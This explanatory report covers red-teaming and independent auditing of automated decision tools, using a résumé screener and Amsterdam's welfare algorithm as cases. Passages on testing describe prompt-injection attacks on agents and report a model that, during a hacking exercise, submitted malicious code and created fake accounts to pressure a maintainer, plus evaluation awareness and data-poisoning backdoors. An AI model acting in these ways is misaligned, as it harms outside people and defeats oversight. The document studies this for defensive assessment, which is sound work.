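In its threat model, the employer guessed that 20% of applicants' attempts to raise their own scores would succeed. The employer can check that guess by red-teaming the tool, which means having people or programs attack it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes red-teaming as common in the military and in cybersecurity. In those fields, security experts or an organization's own staff plan and carry out attacks on its systems, within limits that prevent lasting damage.

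### Planning the test

The employer first sets the scope, meaning what the testers may attack and what they must leave alone. The testers should work on a copy of the tool that holds invented job applications and can't send email to real addresses.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious failure of this kind in July 2026. It gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice then. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).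 AISI found no real-world harm.

The employer then decides how much the testers may know. Keeping the defences secret from them makes the results look better than they should, because real attackers may learn how the defences work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked a defence that relied partly on secrecy. They succeeded in 76% of cases without using any knowledge of its design and in 95% with full knowledge.

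The testers also need a budget of time, computing power and attempts. The effort an attack takes can itself be a useful result. The time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours from one model generation to the next, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, though every system they tested was still vulnerable.

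Everyone should agree before testing on what counts as a successful attack. For the hiring tool, it could be an email containing another applicant's details, or a score at least ten points higher than the same résumé gets without the hidden text. Ordinary software can check both. Testers often use a language model to grade results that require judgment, such as whether an AI agent's reply conceals what it has done. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool these graders, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

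Because a language model's answers vary, testers should try each attack several times. After a repair, they should replay the old attacks and also look for new ones. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) did both with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in *GPT-Red*. Attacks that people had written for earlier models all failed, but new ones from an automated attacker succeeded just under 4% of the time, so a retest that only replayed the old attacks would have found no weaknesses.

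### Four kinds of test

A fixed test set is a list of attacks that testers run unchanged on every system. It takes few resources to run and shows whether an update has made a product less secure, but it goes out of date. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that as models improve, a fixed set increasingly measures how outdated its attacks are.

In human red-teaming, people invent attacks and revise them after seeing the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack AI agents by planting instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agents read. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against each of the 13 models.

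Automated red-teaming uses a program, often another language model, to do this work. The program can make thousands of attempts cheaply, but it may try only a few types of attack. *AutoPI* points out that a test can overstate a system's robustness if it leaves out a type of attack, even when the attacker adapts well within the types it uses.

The fourth kind of test covers the whole product, including its filters, permissions and connections to other software. A product can be safer than the model inside it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each answer before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

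Testing the whole product can also show that an attack works outside the laboratory. Wallace and colleagues let their automated attacker, GPT-Red, practice on a simulation of a vending machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real business. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

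For the hiring tool, a test of the model alone would show how often hidden text changes its output. The employer would have to test the whole product to find out whether an email goes out.

### What a success rate can and can't say

Suppose testers make 300 attempts on the hiring tool and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of 300 failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

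$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

Attackers can try more than once, so even a 1% success rate can be unsafe. With 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. With the 50 attempts a year in the employer's threat model, it is about 40%.

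Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but attacks rarely are. The 300 attempts might consist of ten ideas, each reworded 30 times. If rewording makes no difference, the testers have effectively made only ten attempts, and the true rate for a new idea could be as high as 26%. Khlaaf makes the related point that software in general fails systematically, because of its design, and not at random like a worn-out part.

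An average can also hide where a system is weak. In the competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If participants had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 30 scenarios. The successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios, so 0.5% understates the risk for some uses of the model and overstates it for others.

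Attackers also learn from their attempts, dropping ideas that fail, improving those that nearly work, and reusing those that succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had broken before, at least half worked again. An attacker who has succeeded once in 100 attempts may therefore have a much better than 1% chance of succeeding on the next attempt.

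The attacker's skill matters as well. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They built 100 scenarios in which an AI agent doing a task for a user reads text that an attacker has altered. An attack succeeded if the agent took a particular action unrelated to the task, with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted. The attackers were teams of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

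| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted: weakest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The weakest attacker could make 150 attempts in each of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, or 15,000 in total, and none succeeded. The formula would put that attacker's true success rate below 0.02% per attempt, but this maximum doesn't apply to other attackers. The strongest attacker broke 13 scenarios within the same limit on attempts, a rate of almost 0.09%, which is more than four times that maximum.

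A report of "no successful attacks" is of little use unless readers also know who attacked the system, how many attempts they made, how many different ideas they tried and what they knew about the defences.

### How published defences fared when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in October 2025. Some guard against hidden instructions, and others against users seeking harmful answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually using fixed test sets or weak automated attacks.

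For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to break it and gave the attacker plenty of computing power. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. One defence had let through 2% of attacks on a fixed test set, but let through 96% when the attacker adapted. The most resistant of four filters for detecting attacks failed 71% of the time.

The study shows that the original tests were too weak, but its percentages don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. They also can't be used to rank the defences, which were tested on different tasks.

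Later studies found the same pattern, with smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each defence. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

Both studies tested the defences PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks on them succeeded at most 50% of the time in the 2026 study, compared with 71% to 96% in the earlier one. The two studies used different attackers and at least partly different models, so the success rates don't reflect the defences alone.

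Defences that lower the attack success rate can also keep the agent from doing its job. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that many either were insecure or made the agent much less useful. A filter that blocked every résumé would stop every attack, so the employer should also measure how many ordinary applications still get through.

### Do different testers find the same flaws?

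No study seems to have given the same AI system to several separate red teams and counted the flaws they found in common. The indirect evidence suggests that one team can miss many flaws.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 participants and 11 challenges. About 98% of participants solved the first challenge and about 34% solved the last. If the last challenge had been a real flaw, a tester picked at random would have missed it about two times in three, and three testers working independently would all have missed it about 29% of the time. A real test could be harder because testers, unlike contestants, don't know that a solution exists.

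In the larger competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A red team without that person might have reported far fewer weaknesses.

People can also succeed where automated searches fail. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with more than 500 people in a competition on a subset of their cases. The search succeeded in 69% of these cases, while the people collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the people, because a case counted as a success if any one of them solved it.

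In a similar comparison less than a year later, Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attacks from scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition and had an AI, GPT-Red, write new ones. GPT-Red found working attacks in far more scenarios than the human participants had. Its results show that a better attacker could exceed the competition's success rates, which Dziemian and colleagues had called an upper bound because participants could see more than most real attackers would.

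Kurakin and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Attacks carried over from the human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, but the strongest team of AI agents still successfully attacked Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, and the attackers' goals were mostly harmless, so the model's reluctance to do harm gave it little protection. The 34% therefore measures how well the model ignores planted instructions, not how often criminals could misuse a finished product.

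Human testers are still needed despite these results. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of situations or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often than GPT-Red did.

Searches of past test records can also miss problems. Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases where its models had broken into real systems, and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

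A system can also look safer than it is. A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and an Anthropic review found signs of such suspicion in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. Checks on training data can also fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in small models that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting examples.

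### How security tests compare with bias tests

A verified successful attack proves that the system has a flaw. It doesn't show how often anyone will exploit the flaw. If the testers switched off some defences, it also doesn't show whether the finished product would have blocked the attack. A low impact ratio proves less, because chance or differences in qualifications may explain it.

A clean result tells you more in a bias audit than in a security test. If the audit uses a large random sample of real applicants, and next year's applicants are similar, it can put a meaningful limit on the size of any disparity. A clean security test is weaker evidence because attackers, unlike job applicants, look for what the testers overlooked, and they can use models that didn't exist at the time of the test. As Nasr and colleagues point out, testers can't prove that a defence is robust and can only try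 to break it and fail.

Missed security flaws are easier to demonstrate afterwards than missed bias. Anyone who breaks a supposedly robust defence shows that the earlier test was inadequate, as happened with the 12 published defences. Showing that earlier checks of pymetrics' hiring software had missed disparities required the records of about four million applications, which only the company could supply.

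Employers can't learn from either field what share of real flaws a typical test misses. Experts had listed the threats that applied to a publishing system, so Scandariato and colleagues could calculate that students missed most of them. But nobody has a complete list of the texts that could mislead a language model.

A failed attack is stronger evidence when ordinary software enforces the limit. If the employer chose the narrow design, with its three fixed letters, an engineer can read the code that enforces the limit and test every path through that code.

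## Checking the assessment independently

An engineer can examine that code, applicants' records, test logs and the evidence behind an impact assessment only if someone gives them access. How useful an independent check is depends on what the checker can see, who pays for the check, and who decides what to publish.

### Four kinds of checker

Four kinds of people could check an employer's assessment of its résumé screener.

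| Checker | Usual access | Who pays | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Most of the employer's records, but perhaps not the vendor's | The employer | What managers approve |
| Hired auditor | What the contract allows | Usually the employer or the vendor | What the contract allows, unless a law requires more |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Taxpayers | Its findings, apart from legally protected information |
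| Outside researchers or journalists | Public products and documents, or data that a company agrees to share | Universities, grants or news organizations | Their own findings, within the terms of any data agreement |

An internal team knows the business and can step in before launch, but it reports to the organization whose work it checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) considers such teams too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance, even when the company calls them independent.

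A hired auditor may find problems that the public never hears about. The law firm DLA Piper's note to employers, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), suggests having outside lawyers run a "privileged review" of existing bias audits. Legal privilege generally lets a client keep its lawyers' advice confidential. Such a review is a sensible way for an employer to find and fix mistakes, but applicants can't rely on it because they will never see it.

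Outside researchers have the most freedom to publish but usually the least access. Their evaluations of general-purpose models are more detailed than developers' own, but Reuel and colleagues found that only developers could say with authority where the training data came from or how they treated content moderators. Outsiders can sometimes get both access and freedom. For example, researchers studied pymetrics' records under an agreement that gave the company no veto.

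### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the main case for deeper access. With black-box access, an auditor can only give the system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

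**Outputs.** An auditor who can only submit résumés to the screener can find out whether changing a name changes the score, or whether hidden instructions raise it. Rare triggers are much harder to find. Suppose someone has tampered with the training data so that any résumé containing a certain five-word phrase gets the top score. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{20}$ possible phrases. Testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years.

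**Data and documents.** An auditor who has the training data could instead look for a phrase that often appears in résumés with suspiciously high scores. Data and documents can also show that a group is missing from the examples, that the developer discarded unfavorable tests, or that the software predicts the wrong thing, as the health-care algorithm did when it predicted costs instead of illness. They don't show whether the system in use matches its description.

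**Model internals.** If the screener is a simple formula that deducts five points for a career break, anyone who can read the formula will see the problem. Nobody can read a language model's billions of internal numbers this way, but Casper and co-authors give three reasons why access to them still helps. Attack programs work better when they can calculate which change to the text would most affect the output. Tools for interpreting the model can help diagnose a fault. Training the model a little further can reveal knowledge that doesn't normally appear in its output.

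**Deployment records** show the version in use, the employer's cutoff, how often recruiters overrule the score, and what happened to real applicants. Only such records revealed the disparities in pymetrics' recommendations. More time with the company's code would probably not have revealed them, so an auditor needs not just enough access but the right kind for the question.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about a particular system, works regardless of how the system is built, and is easy to repeat. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, but this is true only if the auditor tests the version people use, with the same settings, and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test. The rest of the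 argument is compatible with the case for deeper access, since the minimum may not be enough.

It also observes that the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor is to being able to rebuild the system, which helps explain why companies resist giving such access. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side keep its information from the other during an evaluation, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

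### How far audits of frontier developers have got

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside experts audit the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, using confidential information to check the companies' claims about safety and security. The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
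|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly outputs from several versions, with some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, company records and staff interviews | Problems in whatever the auditors did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
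| 3. High | Several years, with full access to models, data and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers call the cost estimates highly uncertain. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

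Practice fell well short of this in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and companies could influence the timing, scope and publication of checks that used confidential information. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and developers often updated their systems without giving evaluators access to the new version. The best existing work reached the first level. One example was a review by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work.

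An auditor who tests only a developer's public product could also miss weak security on the computers that store the developer's models. Someone who stole a model from those computers could run it without the product's safeguards.

An employer might learn little about its hiring from even a top-level frontier audit, because bias is not one of the proposal's four risk categories. Those are deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence. Stating a level of assurance would still be useful in hiring. A bias auditor who accepts a vendor's data without checking it could say so next to the result.

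### Canada's peer review, step by step

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out how departments should arrange the outside review that the directive requires:

1. The department confirms that its system is above Level I and so needs a review.
2. The department chooses the reviewers. The guide asks for at least one expert at Levels II and III and two at Level IV, whereas the 2023 text of the directive required two at Level III. Reviewers normally need five years' relevant experience and can come from government, universities, civil society or companies.
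3. Reviewers declare any conflicts of interest, including earlier work on the system, personal ties and payment for the review. The department can still pay a fair fee, preferably to the reviewer's institution. The guide warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems.
4. The two sides sign an agreement, and the department hands over its documents, including bias tests, data sources and security assessments. Reviewers should also get access to the model "where possible". The guide suggests allowing one to three months.
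5. The reviewer compares the answers in the impact assessment with the evidence and confirms the impact level. If something doesn't match, the review stops until the department has dealt with it.
6. The reviewer works through a checklist that includes data quality, fairness, privacy, security and readiness for use, but doesn't have to reproduce the department's results.
7. The reviewer writes a report that separates major problems, which often have to be fixed before launch, from minor ones. Level IV systems need at least two independent reports.
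8. The department writes a response, and the official in charge of the program considers both documents. The department then publishes the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes into production. The guide encourages departments to publish their response too.

The fifth step is the most valuable, because one debatable answer can change a system's level. A reviewer would probably have noticed the contradictory answers on the Knockri form, but the pilot scored too low to require a review. An error that lowers a system to Level I therefore also exempts it from the review most likely to correct the error. The government could fix this by sending a random sample of Level I forms for review.

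Departments also keep a good deal of control over the reviews. They choose and pay the reviewers and supply the documents. If they publish only a summary, they write it in consultation with the reviewer but decide the final wording. The official who considers the report is normally the one responsible for the original assessment. The reviews still have some value, because a named expert who has signed a public report has a reputation to protect.

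### Accreditation and who pays

Accreditation means that a recognized body has checked an auditor's competence and can withdraw its approval. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organizations that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to control its AI work. A certificate shows that an accredited auditor found those procedures in order, but not that a particular screener treats carers fairly.

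New York's hiring law requires auditors to be independent but not to have any professional qualification. The employer or vendor normally pays for the audit and can choose a different auditor the following year.

Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

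Such cases can't show how often payment affects an auditor's findings, but a field experiment on pollution offers some evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much was due to payment alone. Bias auditors do different work but have much the same incentive, and there appears to be no published experiment of this kind on AI audits.

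"Audit-washing" means using a weak or irrelevant audit to make a system look safe or fair. The evidence for it in AI is mostly indirect. According to their auditors, some New York clients paid for audits and then didn't post them. This could hide bad results without anyone writing a false report. The pymetrics audit is a less clear case, because it disclosed that the vendor had funded it and that its scope was narrow.

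To reduce conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contract terms so that companies can't choose auditors for their leniency, and making people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. At the third level of assurance, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also want an accreditation program and a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to scrutinize the case for more auditing, but much less reason to doubt the proposed limits on auditors, which would make the contributors' own work harder.

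### The auditors' side

Auditors can fairly reply that critics blame them for omitting questions nobody asked them to examine. New York's law, for instance, doesn't require an audit to cover disability. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap", because the public takes an audit as a guarantee against fraud when auditors promise less than that.

Cost also limits independent checks. If a thorough audit of a hiring tool cost $300,000, the bottom of the range for a limited frontier audit, it would add $60 per application for an employer with 5,000 applicants a year, but only about 8 cents if spread over a vendor's four million applications. A hiring tool would probably be much cheaper to audit than a frontier model, but the comparison still suggests that vendors could pay for one thorough audit of the software, and each employer could add a cheaper check of its own cutoff and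 applicants.

The auditors' strongest argument is about access, because they can't test records that a client refuses to provide. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, so an evaluator who pushes too hard may not be invited back.

None of this justifies a clean result, however. An auditor who couldn't get the records can say so and decline to reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should hold it against the company, as financial auditing standards already allow.

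### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the hiring law, reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a report on the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

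Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Their article appeared on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and carried out most of the New York audits that reported ratios above 1.

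The published totals don't show how many companies had problems, but we can use them to set rough limits on how far the two reviews agreed. Suppose the 17 problems were at 17 different companies, including the one the city flagged. The reviewers then agreed about 16 of the 32 companies, or 50%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.06. If the problems were concentrated in eight companies, agreement would rise to 78%, but kappa would be only 0.18. Kappa is low in both cases because the city cleared almost every company, so it would often agree by chance with any reviewer who cleared most of them.

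This is an imperfect test of whether competent assessors agree. The department had a formal enforcement workbook but didn't use it, and didn't consult the city's technology office when judging possible violations. The comptroller's staff were looking for weaknesses in the department's work, so they may have been readier to flag doubtful cases. The gap is better evidence that a regulator's finding of no problem can depend on how carefully its staff looked. It doesn't show that any of the tools were biased, since both reviews checked whether published audits met the law's requirements.

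The department had other difficulties. In her *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, who then ran it, told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination. She said the administration that passed the law had provided no new resources to make up for this, and that the department had received few complaints. One reason may be that 75% of the test calls the state comptroller's auditors made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

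Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations the comptroller had found, so nobody has established how many were real.

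The department also cited its limited resources, which is a fair defense, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is a weak defense because the department mostly waits for complaints, and most of the test complaints got lost.

Its capacity has grown since then. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert, reports a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, pricing models and chatbots. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. These changes make closer checks of hiring audits possible, but WilmerHale lists algorithmic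 decisions as only one of several priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions.

The city has a similar problem with its own use of AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes the comptroller's follow-up to a separate audit from 2023. Some risk assessments were still voluntary, and the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will evaluate those tools and handle public complaints, was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall said the budget included six positions for the office, but by August it had announced nothing more about the office's work.

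### Judging whether a review was independent

The word "independent" on a report's cover says little by itself. These facts say more:

- Who chose the reviewer, and whether the organization could replace them if it disliked the findings.
- Who paid, and how much of the reviewer's income comes from that client.
- Whether the reviewer chose the tests and drew the samples, or used what the organization supplied.
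- What the reviewer asked to see and didn't get.
- Who had the final say over publication, including the wording of any summary.
- Whether anyone has rechecked part of the reviewer's work, and could penalize the reviewer for doing it badly.

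## Piloting, approving and monitoring the system

After a reviewer points out a problem, the organization has to fix it, check the fix and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. This work often gets less attention than the assessment. The city of Utrecht wants an ethics check of every algorithm before use, but keeps poor track of whether departments make the recommended improvements, according to Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), a report by the city's auditors. Departments also don't consistently monitor whether their measures against risks work.

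### From a listed risk to a tested safeguard

An outsider can often spot a failure at one of these steps from the documents alone.

| Step | Common failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choose mitigations | The plan is only a promise, such as "staff will take care" | No named owner, deadline or test |
| Check that they work | The team confirms that a safeguard exists but doesn't measure its effect | No figures from before and after |
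| Run a limited pilot | Nobody decides in advance what result would end it | The criteria first appear in the final report |
| Accept the residual risk | Everyone assumes that someone else has approved it | No signature, or only the project manager's |
| Publish | The public description stays as it was before launch | Forecasts where there should be results |
| Monitor | Staff collect figures that nobody has to act on | No recent results by group, and no level that triggers action |
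| Reassess after changes | The team reuses the old assessment for a new version | An assessment older than the model in use |

The benefits agency that suspends payments for six weeks while it investigates claims flagged by software could best reduce harm by continuing to pay until an investigator finds something wrong. This would prevent most of the harm even when the software makes a mistake. A weaker mitigation is to have an employee check each flag before an investigation starts. The agency would need to test this check, since employees may just approve the software's recommendations, as doctors largely did with the health-care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. It could mix 50 claims it knows are correct into the flagged ones. The check works if the employee clears 45 of them, but it protects almost nobody if the employee clears only five.

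Each mitigation also needs an owner, which is easy to forget when a supplier runs the software. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found outsourced algorithms with no agreement on who was responsible for what. The auditors chose the nine algorithms for their risks, so the sample doesn't show how common this was.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

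Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair algorithm for checking welfare applications is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code, documents and several versions of the model. The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, in which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains how it tested the model.

When someone applied for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checked the application for irregularities and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article that Lighthouse Reports produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing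 Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how each input affects the score. It had 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

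The city chose to equalize the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. These were the first model's results by citizenship:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
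| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do, and found that they showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often.

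To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. For example, if a non-Western applicant with a real problem counts as 0.8 of a case and a Western one counts as 1.2, the model learns a weaker link between problems and the characteristics non-Western applicants tend to share. The city shifted the weights the other way for applications with nothing wrong. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap between men and women remained, and Lighthouse Reports found that a gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

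### The council that said no

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed it. The team presented the algorithm to the council in late 2021. Its members still objected after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they advised the city to stop the project.

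They argued in their letter that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was "disproportionate". They considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk and objected to the lack of democratic control, according to the city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam. The team removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start.

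The Participation Council's advice therefore changed the model but not the decision to build it. In its summary, the city calls citizen participation "crucial", which fairly describes its role in the design work. But the members had asked for something else, and they stopped taking part after six months.

### What happened in the pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision, according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use.

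The biases came back, mostly in the opposite direction.

| Who was wrongly flagged more often? | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in tests | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens, by about 30% | Almost no gap | Dutch citizens |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men, with little change | Women, by 22% |
| By parenthood | Not tested | Full-time parents | Full-time parents, by more | Applicants with children |

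The city had not noticed the effect on parents. A spokesperson later said that its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to uncover a real problem. The city's summary says the model "appeared to perform better" with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse's methodology says the model fully replaced the old process, which made a direct comparison of bias impossible.

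The journalists' account is better supported because it rests on counts of correct and mistaken flags for eight demographic splits. The city produced those counts by running the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. But the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences between the figures deserve caution.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. The city council examined the evaluation in early 2024 and endorsed his decision on April 17. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

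### Why the tests and the pilot disagreed

Nobody has established the cause, and several things changed at once between the tests and the pilot.

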